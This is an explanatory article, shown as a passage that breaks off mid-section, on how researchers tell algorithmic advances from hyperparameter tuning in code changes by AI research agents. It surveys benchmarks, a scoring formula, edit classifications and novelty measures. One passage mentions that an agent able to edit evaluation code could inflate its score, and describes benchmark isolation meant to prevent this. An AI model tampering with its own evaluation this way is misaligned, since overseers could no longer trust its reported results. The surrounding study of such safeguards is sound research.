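# Measuring whether AI research agents produce algorithmic advances or engineering tuning

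## What a research agent changes, and why the score does not reveal it

An AI research agent is an AI model with tools that proposes changes to machine-learning code, runs experiments and revises its work with little human help. During 2025 and 2026, several research groups had such agents improve the code that trains other AI models and measured their progress. An agent returns changed code and, if things went well, a better score than the original code had. The score does not show what kind of change produced the improvement. The agent may have found a better way for a model to learn, or it may have adjusted a few settings of the old way, which is useful but a different achievement. Researchers disagree about how to tell these apart and which changes count as algorithmic advances.

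### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the output useful. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next.

To train a language model, a programmer needs data, an architecture and a loss. The data is a large body of text. The architecture, which the programmer chooses, is the shape of the formula, meaning how many layers of arithmetic the text passes through and how each layer combines information from different positions in the text. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a language model, it is usually −log p averaged over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A model that always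 gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The update rule turns the loss into learning. For each small batch of text, the program works out the gradient g, which is how fast the loss would rise if a given weight rose a little, and then moves that weight the other way. The simplest rule is

w ← w − η·g

where w is the weight and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Programmers call the code that applies the rule an optimizer. Language models mostly use more elaborate ones than this. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the direction and size of the step. The program repeats the update thousands of times.

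Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, are settings that someone has to pick before a training run starts, because training changes only the model's weights. Tuning means changing the hyperparameters, the length of training, or the size of the model while keeping the learning method the same.

All of this takes little code. *microgpt*, a February 2026 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a dataset, a tokenizer, gradient computation, a small architecture, the Adam optimizer and the loops that train and run the model into 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes. Practical training scripts are longer, and much of the extra code handles memory, speed and record-keeping.

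They also have more settings. In 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a project that lets an agent work on the training script of a language model with about 50 million weights. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted that script's hyperparameters mechanically, by taking every name in capital letters that is assigned a fixed value at the top level of the file. They found fourteen, including four learning rates for different groups of weights and the number of layers, which starts at 8. Many people would call the number of layers part of the architecture, so even a rule this simple does not separate hyperparameters from architecture exactly where everyone would expect.

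### The agent's loop

The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* describes the short cycle that the autoresearch agent repeats. The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks the score, then keeps the edit if the score improved or reverts it if not. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. The score is the loss converted into bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes.

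*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle more formally. At each step the agent receives the current code and a summary of what has happened so far. It produces a one-sentence description of a change and a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. A separate program runs the patched code and measures the result. Typically, an acceptance rule keeps the patch only if the score improves by more than a noise threshold, because two runs of identical code with different random starting weights will not score exactly the same. Some patches crash before they can be scored, for example because the model is too large for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Ferreira and colleagues record such runs as 100 bits per byte, against about 0.991 for the untouched script, to steer the search methods in their comparison away from them.

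Keep-or-revert is the simplest way to choose the next experiment. Other methods develop several lines of work at once, as a tree of versions or as a population from which the agent breeds new candidates. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares agents of all these types on the same tasks, with the same code editor and the same program for running experiments, and allows each agent 100 steps. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that each specialise in a part of the training code, such as the architecture, the data or the schedule, and read a shared log of earlier attempts, including failures.

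An agent that can edit the evaluation code can use that access to raise its score. Ning and colleagues therefore keep the evaluation, including the clock that times the run, outside the files that count as the agent's recipe. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) lets agents write to only one folder and saves a snapshot of the code after every edit. It then picks the snapshot that did best on development data and tests it on data the agent could not see.

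An agent's submission is the final code it hands in for scoring. It is natural to compare it with the baseline, the unmodified starting code, which the evaluators run and score under the same conditions. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents four hours on one GPU to rewrite a repository's training code. The evaluators then keep only the patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the repository and train from the beginning for up to twelve hours. They train the original code in the same way. Hardware, time limit and evaluation data are identical, so a real difference in score has to come from the patch.

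It does not have to come from any particular part of the patch, though.

### An invented patch

Suppose an agent works overnight on a small language-model training script and submits a patch with five edits. The patch and all its numbers are hypothetical.

The agent has raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0005.

The agent has fixed a memory problem. The script kept a large table of intermediate results in memory after it was done with them, and the patch releases the table. This is an infrastructure change, which alters how the code runs and is not meant to alter what the model learns. But the agent has used the freed memory to double the batch size from 32 sequences to 64.

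The agent's patch replaces the script's optimizer, AdamW (a variant of Adam), with Muon. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that no single direction dominates. It was already in the software library that the script imports, so the agent did not write it.

The agent has added a term called z-loss, copied from a published paper, to the training loss. A language model turns its raw output scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, Z. Z-loss is a small multiple of (log Z)², and it keeps the raw scores from drifting towards very large values.

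Finally, the agent has inserted an unfamiliar normalisation step. Normalisation rescales the numbers passed between layers to keep them within a steady range, and the standard versions use only the current layer's values. The agent's version divides by a running average over the current layer and all the layers below it. A comment in the code explains the arithmetic but cites no source. The engineer who reads the patch has not seen the step before, but it may already have been published.

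The individual edits are plausible. In logs of autoresearch-style runs, He and colleagues show an agent changing one of Adam's settings from 0.95 to 0.97, replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and halving the batch size to fit longer text sequences.

### One score for five edits

The evaluation reports only that the baseline script scores 1.000 bits per byte and the patched script scores 0.970. The table shows two ways the five edits could have produced this difference.

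| Edit in the invented patch | Lines changed | Reduction in bits per byte, case A | Reduction in bits per byte, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 1 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Memory fix and larger batch | 14 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Different optimizer | 2 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| Added loss term | 3 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar normalisation step | 9 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Whole patch | 29 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

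In case A, the whole gain comes from a changed setting and a repair, and the parts of the patch that look like research contribute nothing. In case B, nearly all of the gain comes from the strange normalisation step, and the new optimizer made the result worse, but the rest of the patch hid this. An evaluator who sees only the score of 0.970 cannot tell which case occurred.

Even the table makes attribution look easier than it is, because it treats the contributions as additive. A learning rate that suits AdamW may be wrong for Muon, so the effect of the first edit may depend on whether the third is present. An experimenter can use ablation, which means removing or reverting one change at a time to see how much of the gain disappears. But measuring all the interactions requires running every combination of the five edits, or 2⁵ = 32 runs. For a single patch on one machine, that takes under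 three hours if each run lasts five minutes, but sixteen days if each lasts twelve hours.

The agent's own loop does part of this work, since it tests edits as it goes. But it measures each edit against whatever code the agent had accumulated by then, so a different order could have given different figures, and an agent can put several edits into one trial. The final score omits even this partial record. Zou and colleagues object that most existing benchmarks compress the search into a single number, and they add twelve measures of how an agent explored, such as how far its code moved from the baseline and how early the gains arrived. These measures do not classify the edits by kind.

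Time limits make the score even harder to interpret. If training always stops after five minutes, faster code gets through more text, which usually produces a better model. The gains that Karpathy sets aside as efficiency therefore look the same in the score as better learning. One of the tasks that Ning and colleagues use allows this by design, letting the agent speed up the code and use the time saved to train on more data.

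Counting changed lines doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change either. In the invented patch, the memory fix takes up nearly half the lines, while the new optimizer takes up only two, though it replaces the rule for updating every weight in the model. Chi and colleagues make the general point that a single changed line can replace a learning rule, while a thousand-line reorganisation can leave the training procedure unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use lines of code as a rough measure of a solution's complexity, and they call even that use imperfect.

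So someone has to read the patch, or have another program read it. This also applies outside neural network research. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write solvers for routing and scheduling problems without training a model, and it examines their code changes as well as the quality of their solutions.

### Why the kind of change matters

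People care which edit got this small model below 0.970 because they hope to use the result elsewhere. The best learning rate depends on model size, batch size and run length, so a value that an agent found in five-minute runs may be useless for a run that lasts weeks. A better learning method is more likely to carry over to later training runs, including, as Chi and colleagues stress, the run that produces the next agent.

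This is only a tendency. Some settings transfer well, and many clever methods help a small model but do nothing for a large one. An algorithmic change, meaning a change to the learning method itself (the architecture, the loss, the update rule or the training signal), may be old, useless or both. The loss term added in the invented patch fits this definition, but it is copied, and in case A it achieves nothing. Whether it should count towards an agent's record as a researcher depends on what the count is for.

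Researchers have given four answers to the question of what counts as an algorithmic advance. Some classify a change by what it modifies, so an edit to the loss or the update rule counts and an edit to the batch size does not. Others ask how much the change differs from known methods, and give little credit for a competent copy of a published technique. Others set a stricter standard, requiring a gain that experimenters can attribute to the change itself and reproduce on other data, tasks or model sizes. Some doubt that the distinction is worth drawing, because they think what matters is whether the improvement is useful.

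## The view that the part of the code changed decides

The most direct way to classify a patch is to look at which part of the training procedure it modifies. Chi and colleagues distinguish edits that change a number the training algorithm takes as given from edits that rewrite the algorithm. Anyone who can read the code can apply this test without searching the literature for precedents or running more experiments. Chi and colleagues give a separate argument for counting algorithmic changes on their own, based on what later training runs inherit.

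### Why single out the learning method

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successor and the successor does the same. Chi and colleagues divide the work an agent could do in this loop into three levels: systems engineering, data and algorithmic design. They think the first two run into limits.

Systems engineering makes the same computation run faster. A GPU can do a limited amount of arithmetic and move a limited amount of data to and from its memory each second. These two limits, which engineers call the roofline, cap the speed of any program. If a training script already gets half of what the hardware can deliver, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

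The amount of text people have written limits the data available for training. Models can generate more, but Chi and colleagues argue that this text largely repeats what a model already contains. Adding text also brings diminishing returns. As the amount of text D grows, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss it could reach shrinks roughly as D^−β, so each halving of the gap takes 2^(1/β) times as much text. With β = 0.5, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, halving the gap once takes 4 times the original text, twice takes 16 times, and three times takes 64 times.

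A better learning method gets more capability from the same amount of computing. If a new update rule reaches the same loss with half the computing, every later run can use it, and a second discovery of the same size would reduce the computing needed to a quarter of the original. Chi and colleagues give four examples of methods that were developed once and have brought gains ever since: Adam, layer normalization, DPO (which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers) and GRPO (a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question).

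The argument is more convincing about ceilings than about inheritance. Later runs also inherit faster GPU code and cleaner datasets, so algorithms must differ in having a higher ceiling. The four famous methods are weak evidence of that, because they are famous for having lasted, and many published methods did not. Chi and colleagues' experiments don't test inheritance either, because they rerun each patch for longer but with the same starting model and task that the agent worked on. The argument gives a good reason to count algorithmic changes separately, but it doesn't show that any particular change will keep producing improvements.

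Chi and colleagues' second reason concerns skill. A machine learning scientist watches a training run, notices a problem, such as that one penalty term has come to dominate the loss, and changes the responsible part of the algorithm. An agent can find a better learning rate by trying several, but repairing a learning method usually takes some idea of what is wrong with it. A benchmark that mixes the two tasks cannot show whether the agent had such an idea.

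### Four hours of work, then a clean run

AI4AI-Bench consists of ten research repositories in a fixed state. Chi and colleagues chose repositories that have a training algorithm their authors actually use, a fixed starting model, and a result that an evaluator can reproduce within half a day on one GPU. Eight of them train a model. The ninth averages the weights of 72 already trained image classifiers, and the tenth prunes a language model, deleting many of its weights to make it smaller. Chi and colleagues kept these two because deciding which weights to delete is as much an algorithmic question as deciding how to train.

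The agent has four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia GPU. It can edit everything, start its own training runs and check, any number of times, a proxy metric that takes little compute. When the time is up, only the patch is passed on, without the agent's trained weights, saved intermediate results or notes.

After the clean run of up to twelve hours, the evaluators score the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on the eight training tasks and count only the best one. Chi and colleagues fixed the scoring program before the first run, and the agent has no access to it.

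This keeps the agent from testing candidates on the final measure, but the agent can sometimes see some of the same data. When the task is to train a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs in the final test. On another task, the proxy and the final measure use entirely different sets of mathematics problems.

The original code runs under the same limits but does not necessarily train for the same length of time. On one task, a language model learns to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The original script finishes training in about 46 minutes. The agent's instructions are to write a recipe that makes real use of the twelve hours, so a submission can beat the original partly by training for longer.

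### The scoring formula

The ten final measures include a perplexity, an aesthetic score and several success rates, and nobody can average those as they stand. Chi and colleagues therefore convert each result to a common scale on which 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the original code and 1 is a perfect result. If x is the submission's result, the score σ is

σ(x) = 0.1 · (φ(x) − φ₀) / (φ_b − φ₀), if the submission is no better than the original code

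σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 · (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ* − φ_b), if it is better

The function φ puts the measure on a scale where higher is better and equal steps mean equal progress. Its value is φ₀ for the know-nothing model, φ_b for the original code and φ* for the perfect result. A submission that produces no usable model gets 0.

The first line covers failures. The original reward-model code ranks 74.9% of the pairs correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. One submission ranked 64.4% correctly, so it scored 0.1 × (64.4 − 50) / (74.9 − 50) = 0.058.

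The pruning task shows why φ is needed. Its measure is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, and lower is better. The original code leaves a perplexity of 53.4, one submission reached 16.2, and a perfect model would have 1. In raw perplexity, the submission seems to close 37.2 of the 52.4 points, or 71% of the distance. But perplexity exaggerates differences at the high end, so Chi and colleagues take φ to be minus its logarithm, which turns it back into a loss:

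log 53.4 = 3.98, log 16.2 = 2.79, log 1 = 0

The submission removed 1.19 of the 3.98, which is 30%, and its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

A perplexity of 1 would require predicting every token of the test text with certainty, which no model can do, so even an excellent submission will score well below 1 on this task. On Sokoban, a submission only has to solve every board to score 1.

### What the agents achieved

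In August 2026 Chi and colleagues reported results for six models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Five of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model produces while thinking. This gave 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. Scores fell below 0.1 in 124 attempts, which means the agent produced either something worse than the code it started with or no usable model.

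| What the repository does | Final measure | Original code | Best submission | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model to write code | Rate of passing solutions | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| Trains a model to play Sokoban | Share of boards solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trains a student model on a teacher model's guidance | Competition mathematics accuracy | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.121 |
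| Trains a reward model | Percentage of pairs ranked correctly | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.179 |
| Trains a chat model on preferences (DPO) | Share of prompts with all instructions followed | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.409 |
| Trains an image generator by reinforcement learning | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
| Makes a language model forget chosen material | Balance of forgetting and remaining ability | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
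| Trains a generator of molecules | Loss on test molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Averages 72 image classifiers | Image accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.143 |
| Prunes a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

On six of the ten tasks, the best of the 29 configurations scored about 0.2 or less. The other four tasks account for most of the variation in the averages, so a comparison between two groups of submissions can depend heavily on which tasks each group comes from.

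### Eight families of change

Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to sort the changes in each of the agents' patches into eight families, four that they counted as changes to the learning method and four that they did not.

| How this run goes | How the model learns |
|---|---|
| How long it trains and how often it saves | The loss, by adding, removing or reweighting a term |
| Hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size | The supervision, by introducing a signal that was not there before |
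| Which checkpoint to keep | The update rule, by replacing it with another |
| How much trainable capacity to add, and where | The data that the procedure trains on |

A patch usually belongs to several families, 3.13 on average, since someone who changes a loss often has to reset a hyperparameter too. Chi and colleagues therefore count how many submissions change anything on the learning side. The classification covers the 280 submissions from the GPT and Claude models, and the classifier found nothing to classify in 17. Of the remaining 263, 141 (54%) change only the run side and 122 (46%) change how the model learns.

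Of the 263 submissions, 253 change how long the model trains or how often the program saves it. This may be partly due to the instructions, since at least the Sokoban ones call for a long run and a plan for saving checkpoints. On the learning side, 87 submissions change the loss, 66 the supervision and 21 the data. Counting data as part of learning is odd, because the argument for the benchmark treats data as a separate level with its own ceiling, but 21 submissions are too few to change the overall pattern much.

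The hypothetical patch from the previous section would count among the 122, because it replaces the optimizer and adds a loss term. The test measures what an agent attempted, so the patch would count both in case A, where those two edits achieve nothing, and in case B, where the new optimizer does harm.

Submissions that change the learning side of the code score higher on average than those that don't, 0.226 against 0.126. The standard error of the difference is 0.022, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. To check whether a single task was responsible, Chi and colleagues left out Sokoban, where several agents reached a perfect score. The difference fell by about half, with averages of 0.182 and 0.128. They also checked each model separately and found the same ordering in four of five.

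They add that nobody assigned agents at random to change the learning method. Stronger models change it more often, and they would presumably also write better patches of any other kind. Some tasks may both invite a change of method and have more room for improvement, and leaving out one task cannot rule this out. The difference between submissions that changed the method and those that didn't therefore does not measure how much an agent would gain by changing it.

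Reasoning effort has a clearer effect on what agents attempt. The share of submissions that change how the model learns is 8% at the lowest setting, then 39%, 33%, 49%, 65% and 64% at the five higher settings. The average score rises from 0.094 at the lowest setting to 0.196 at the highest. Only the three GPT-5.6 models offered the lowest setting, so the 8% is about two submissions out of at most thirty. Still, within those three models the average score rises at every step, from 0.094 to 0.204. They also work more at higher effort, with the median number of evaluations in the four hours rising from 4 to 16 and the median number of edited lines from 18 to 246.

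Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by leading agents to try the harder kind of change. The numbers fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that an agent running four times as many tests finds more improvements of every kind. Effort also prevents failures, since 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest effort settings.

### Two submissions that changed the method

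The pruning repository deletes about 70% of the weights of OPT-6.7B, a language model, in a single pass and then stops. One agent replaced this with three stages. First, it used a different rule to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the rest. Then it trained the pruned model's layers to imitate the original's. Finally, it trained the whole pruned model for 666 steps to imitate the original's output. Perplexity fell from 53.4 to just over 13.

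The first attempt had gone badly, with a perplexity of 572. According to the agent's notes, the step that set how many weights to remove from each layer had overwritten the first layer's input, so the pruning step used the last layer's activations instead. This is the sort of diagnosis that Chi and colleagues hope to see, although the problem was a bug rather than a weakness in the learning method.

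The Sokoban repository uses GRPO, in which the model plays many games and training makes the moves from its more successful games more likely. The model solves 60 of the 512 test boards before training and 87 after the original training. The agents that reached a perfect score decided to show the model how to win first. They generated large numbers of boards, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves, which is called imitation learning. One agent added DAgger, an established technique in which the model plays for itself and the program supplies the correct move for each position the model reaches, so that the model also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

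Judged by the part of the code changed, both submissions are clearly algorithmic, because each replaces the procedure by which the model learns. They qualify even though distillation (training one model to imitate another) and imitation learning are both old. Chi and colleagues instead note that the agents behind such submissions built a way to measure the problem before they changed the method. They consider this rare among the 263.

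### Who checks the labels

The split into 141 and 122 depends entirely on how one language model classified the patches. Chi and colleagues report no comparison between the model's labels and a human reader's, even in the appendices. If the model tends to mistake an elaborate learning-rate schedule for a new update rule, for instance, readers could not tell from the published figures.

Other researchers who sort edits by the part they change have done more. He and colleagues derived nine categories from 187 edits in other people's public logs and fixed them before starting their own runs. A simple program assigns each edit to a category by looking for keywords in its description. On 200 further edits they compared the program's labels with those of a language model and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance,

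κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of edits on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. Two automatic methods can share a mistake, so this is not yet a comparison with people, but He and colleagues also report that their main finding holds under human labelling.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) compares a language model's labels directly with a human's. Its categories, also nine, include hyperparameter tuning, architectural change, efficiency and bug fixes. The first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, then measured how far the two agreed. Zou and colleagues did not use a language model and had one PhD student label five random steps from every run by hand, 1,620 in all. This removes the worry about an automatic judge, but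 agreement between labellers can't be measured with only one.

The results from the hand-labelled sample differ from those of AI4AI-Bench. In May 2026 Zou and colleagues found that most edits were algorithmic for all six agent designs they tested, each running on GPT-5.4. They count schedules and sampling strategies as algorithmic, which explains some of the difference. They also label individual steps, most of which an agent will discard, whereas Chi and colleagues label final submissions. The task descriptions Zou and colleagues use also explicitly invite the agent to propose entirely new algorithms. They report that the type of edit does not by itself predict performance, because its effect depends on the agent and the task, which is another reason for caution about the difference between 0.226 and 0.126.

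Sorting edits by part can also show how an agent's search develops. He and colleagues followed an autoresearch-style agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, through 300 rounds of improving a chat model's training. They measured the variety among its 20 most recent successful edits by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of edits in each category. If the edits were spread evenly over n categories, H would be log n, so e^H can be read as an effective number of categories. H fell from 1.76 to 1.18, or from about six effective categories to about three. The text of the patches stayed as varied as before, so someone comparing only the changed lines would have thought the agent was still exploring widely.

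### A simpler rule: does the idea need new code?

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two categories. An idea is hyperparameter tuning if changing the existing configuration is enough to carry it out, and algorithmic if it needs something the original code did not support. A language model applies this rule to each idea. Nobody has to decide what belongs to the learning method, but the result depends on which options the original programmer happened to include.

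In January 2026 Si and colleagues reported ten rounds of search by each of three models, GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Claude-4.5-Opus, on two tasks. In each round, the model proposes ideas in ordinary language and writes the code for them, and a program runs the experiments. After the first round, the model also receives earlier results. It has to form some new ideas by combining earlier ones that beat the baseline, and make others completely different. The share of combined ideas grows as the search goes on.

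The first task is to improve GRPO training for a small mathematics model within a fixed time. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Because the model changes between writing the answers and being trained on them, GRPO also weights each answer by how much its probability has shifted, and it clips that weight to limit any single answer's influence. The original code reaches 48.0% accuracy.

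The second task, nanoGPT, is to train a language model with 124 million weights for 25 minutes. The original code reaches a loss of 3.255. Each model produced 500 ideas on the first task and 800 on the second.

| Task and model | Algorithmic share of ideas (the rest are tuning) | Average, tuning | Average, algorithmic | Best, tuning | Best, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (accuracy), GPT-5 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
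| GRPO, Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 58.9% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| GRPO, Claude-4.5-Opus | 96.3% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| nanoGPT (loss, lower is better), GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| nanoGPT, Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| nanoGPT, Claude-4.5-Opus | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

By this rule, all three models propose mostly algorithmic ideas, though Si and colleagues note that some of these closely resemble papers only a few months old. Algorithmic ideas are riskier than tuning ideas. Their average result is worse in five of the six rows, and on nanoGPT the typical algorithmic idea produces a clearly worse model than the original code does. Yet the best result in four rows comes from an algorithmic idea, and Si and colleagues conclude that the most effective ideas are algorithmic in most cases.

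However, GPT-5 proposed about 475 algorithmic ideas and only 25 tuning ideas on the GRPO task, and the best of 475 tries will usually beat the best of 25 even if both kinds are equally promising. Claude-4.5-Sonnet is the only model that proposed plenty of both, and its tuning ideas beat its algorithmic ones by two percentage points on GRPO and tied with them on nanoGPT.

Sonnet's 69.4% is the best GRPO result in the study, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. Sonnet removed the reweighting and the clipping, then carefully tuned what was left. The original code already offered that simpler loss as an option, so the change counts as tuning under the rule, though a different loss would fall on the learning side in Chi and colleagues' families.

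The best nanoGPT result, a loss of 3.141 from Claude-4.5-Opus, counts as algorithmic, but it comes from a bundle of changes. The bundle adds connections that skip over layers and widens part of the network. It also raises the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.00168, shortens the warm-up from 256 steps to 173 and evaluates a running average of the weights. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the best ideas on this task mix heavy tuning with changes to the architecture. Of the single algorithmic ideas they list as having run successfully, the best lets the model learn how strongly each part of its attention mechanism contributes. It reaches a loss of 3.239, an improvement of 0.016 over the original code, compared with 0.114 for the bundle.

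Chi and colleagues find that algorithmic submissions have the higher average, while Si and colleagues' table mostly shows the reverse for ideas. The two results are compatible because a submission is what an agent chose to keep after four hours of testing, when it has already discarded many of its bad ideas. Si and colleagues include the bad ideas in their averages. An agent that tries ten new loss functions, breaks training with nine and submits the one that works would have a low average in their table but score well in AI4AI-Bench.

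## The view that distance from known methods decides

Classifying edits by the part of the code they change gives a copied method as much credit as a new one. The hypothetical patch from the first section counts as algorithmic because of its ready-made optimizer and borrowed loss term, though a student with a textbook could have added both. The best Sokoban submissions in AI4AI-Bench also count as algorithmic, although they rely on the old method of imitation learning.

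Some researchers therefore require an advance to differ from what people have already published. The best argument for this requirement is that an agent that only assembles known techniques depends on people to supply them, and will eventually run out. If a training procedure has ten parts and people have published four options for each, the agent can build 4¹⁰, or about a million, different procedures. Once it has found the good ones, it can get no further until someone publishes a new option. An agent that invents options doesn't have this limit. So whether AI can keep improving AI, the question behind Chi and colleagues' benchmark, depends heavily on whether agents can invent techniques as well as assemble them.

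Another, more practical reason is that anyone can use a published technique after reading the paper. An agent that applies it saves an engineer some work, which may be worth a lot of money, but nobody learns a new method from the result.

To enforce the requirement, someone has to measure how different two methods are. Comparing the text of the code doesn't work, because two programmers can write the same algorithm differently, and two different algorithms can share most of their code.

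### Methods as coordinates

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, describe every method as a list of choices. For each task, they collect published human methods and any available code. Language-model agents summarise each method, group operations that do the same job into modules, and list the options people have used in each module. Human experts review the modules and options, and the agents revise them until the experts accept them. Yang and colleagues call the result the task's design space. A method's coordinate in this space is the option it uses in each module. Coordinates leave out hyperparameters, so two methods that differ only in learning rate have the same coordinate.

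The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Mathematicians call this the Hamming distance:

d(m₁, m₂) = the number of modules v for which x_v(m₁) ≠ x_v(m₂)

Here x_v(m) is the option that method m uses in module v. To compare an agent's method a with the whole set H of collected human methods, the researchers take the distance to the closest one:

d(a, H) = the smallest d(a, h) for any h in H

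An agent may also make a choice that no human method in the collection makes. If the choice fits an existing module, the researchers add it to that module's options and the method stays inside the space. If the modules cannot describe the method at all, the researchers label it "out of space".

Suppose the task is to identify birds in photographs and the space has four modules. The methods in this table are invented.

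| Method | Network | Changes to training photos | Loss | Final prediction | Distance to nearest human method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | Convolutional | Crops | Cross-entropy | One model | |
| Human 2 | Transformer | Crops | Contrastive | One model | |
| Human 3 | Transformer | Blends | Cross-entropy | Average of several | |
| Agent A | Transformer | Crops | Contrastive | One model | 0 |
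| Agent B | Transformer | Crops | Cross-entropy | Average of several | 1 |
| Agent C | Transformer | Crops | A loss nobody has used | One model | 1 |
| Agent D | Convolutional | Blends | Contrastive | Average of several | 2 |

Agent A's distance is 0, even though it may have found a much better learning rate than human 2. Agent B differs from human 1 in two ways (the network and the final prediction), from human 2 in two ways (the loss and the final prediction), and from human 3 in one way (the changes to the photos). Its distance is the smallest of these counts, which is 1.

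The measure counts how many modules differ and ignores how much they differ, so recombining known options can give a greater distance than inventing a new one. Agent D uses only known options and gets a distance of 2, while Agent C has invented a loss function and gets 1. Many recombinations are possible, since two known options in each of four modules give 16 combinations, of which the three humans have used only three.

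An agent that skipped training and copied the label of the most similar photo would have no loss function, so it might count as out of space.

### Where the agents' methods fell

In August 2026 Yang and colleagues reported results on six tasks: recognising bird species, detecting emotions in text, classifying papers in a citation network, predicting links between proteins, and two kinds of time-series forecasting. They collected 327 human reference entries, ranging from 24 for the emotion task to 81 for the citation network. They tested six agents. Three were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The others were Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5, and Codex and a research system called MLEvolve, both with GPT 5.5. Each agent attempted each task with and without a prepared folder of the human papers and code, making 72 configurations. Each configuration had up to 24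 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten methods.

| Position of the agent's method | Share of methods |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate as a human method | 45.3% |
| One module away from the nearest human method | 28.4% |
| Two or more modules away | 23.1% |
| Out of space | 3.2% |

73.7% of the methods lie within one module of something a person has published. The agents also kept returning to the same few designs, with the ten attempts in a configuration covering a median of only 3.5 different coordinates.

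MLEvolve is the exception, since only 16.4% of its methods match a human method in all modules or all but one, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other five agents. More than half of its methods differ from every human method in at least three modules. Codex uses the same language model, but its methods are much closer to human ones, so the distance depends on the program that runs the search as well as on the model. MLEvolve also had the worst average rank of the six agents.

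In 10 of the 72 configurations, the agent matched or beat the best human result in the collection. Eight of those were on the emotion task, where the best human score was 0.5518 and the best agent score was 0.5635. The other two were on birds and weather forecasting. In all ten, the agent's best method was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Ensembles are among the most dependable ways to gain a little accuracy, given enough computing power.

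Unusual methods mostly did badly. None of the 23 out-of-space methods reached the top quarter of results for its task. If position had nothing to do with quality, the chance of that would be 0.75²³, or about 1 in 750. That figure overstates the certainty, because attempts from the same run resemble each other. In five of the six tasks, the best agent method differed from a human method by at most one module. In the sixth, weather forecasting, the best agent method differed from every human method in three modules, and its error was 0.207, lower than the human record of 0.217.

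Yang and colleagues conclude that agents mostly reuse and recombine human choices. Most of these choices must have come from the models' training rather than from the papers the agents received, because the agents opened only 5.4% of those papers, and half the configurations that reached the best human result had no folder of papers. What the training data contained is a separate question.

### A rubric in place of a map

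A design space takes a lot of work to build and suits only tasks with many published solutions. An alternative is to ask someone who knows the field whether the core idea is familiar. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model as the first reader and people as the second.

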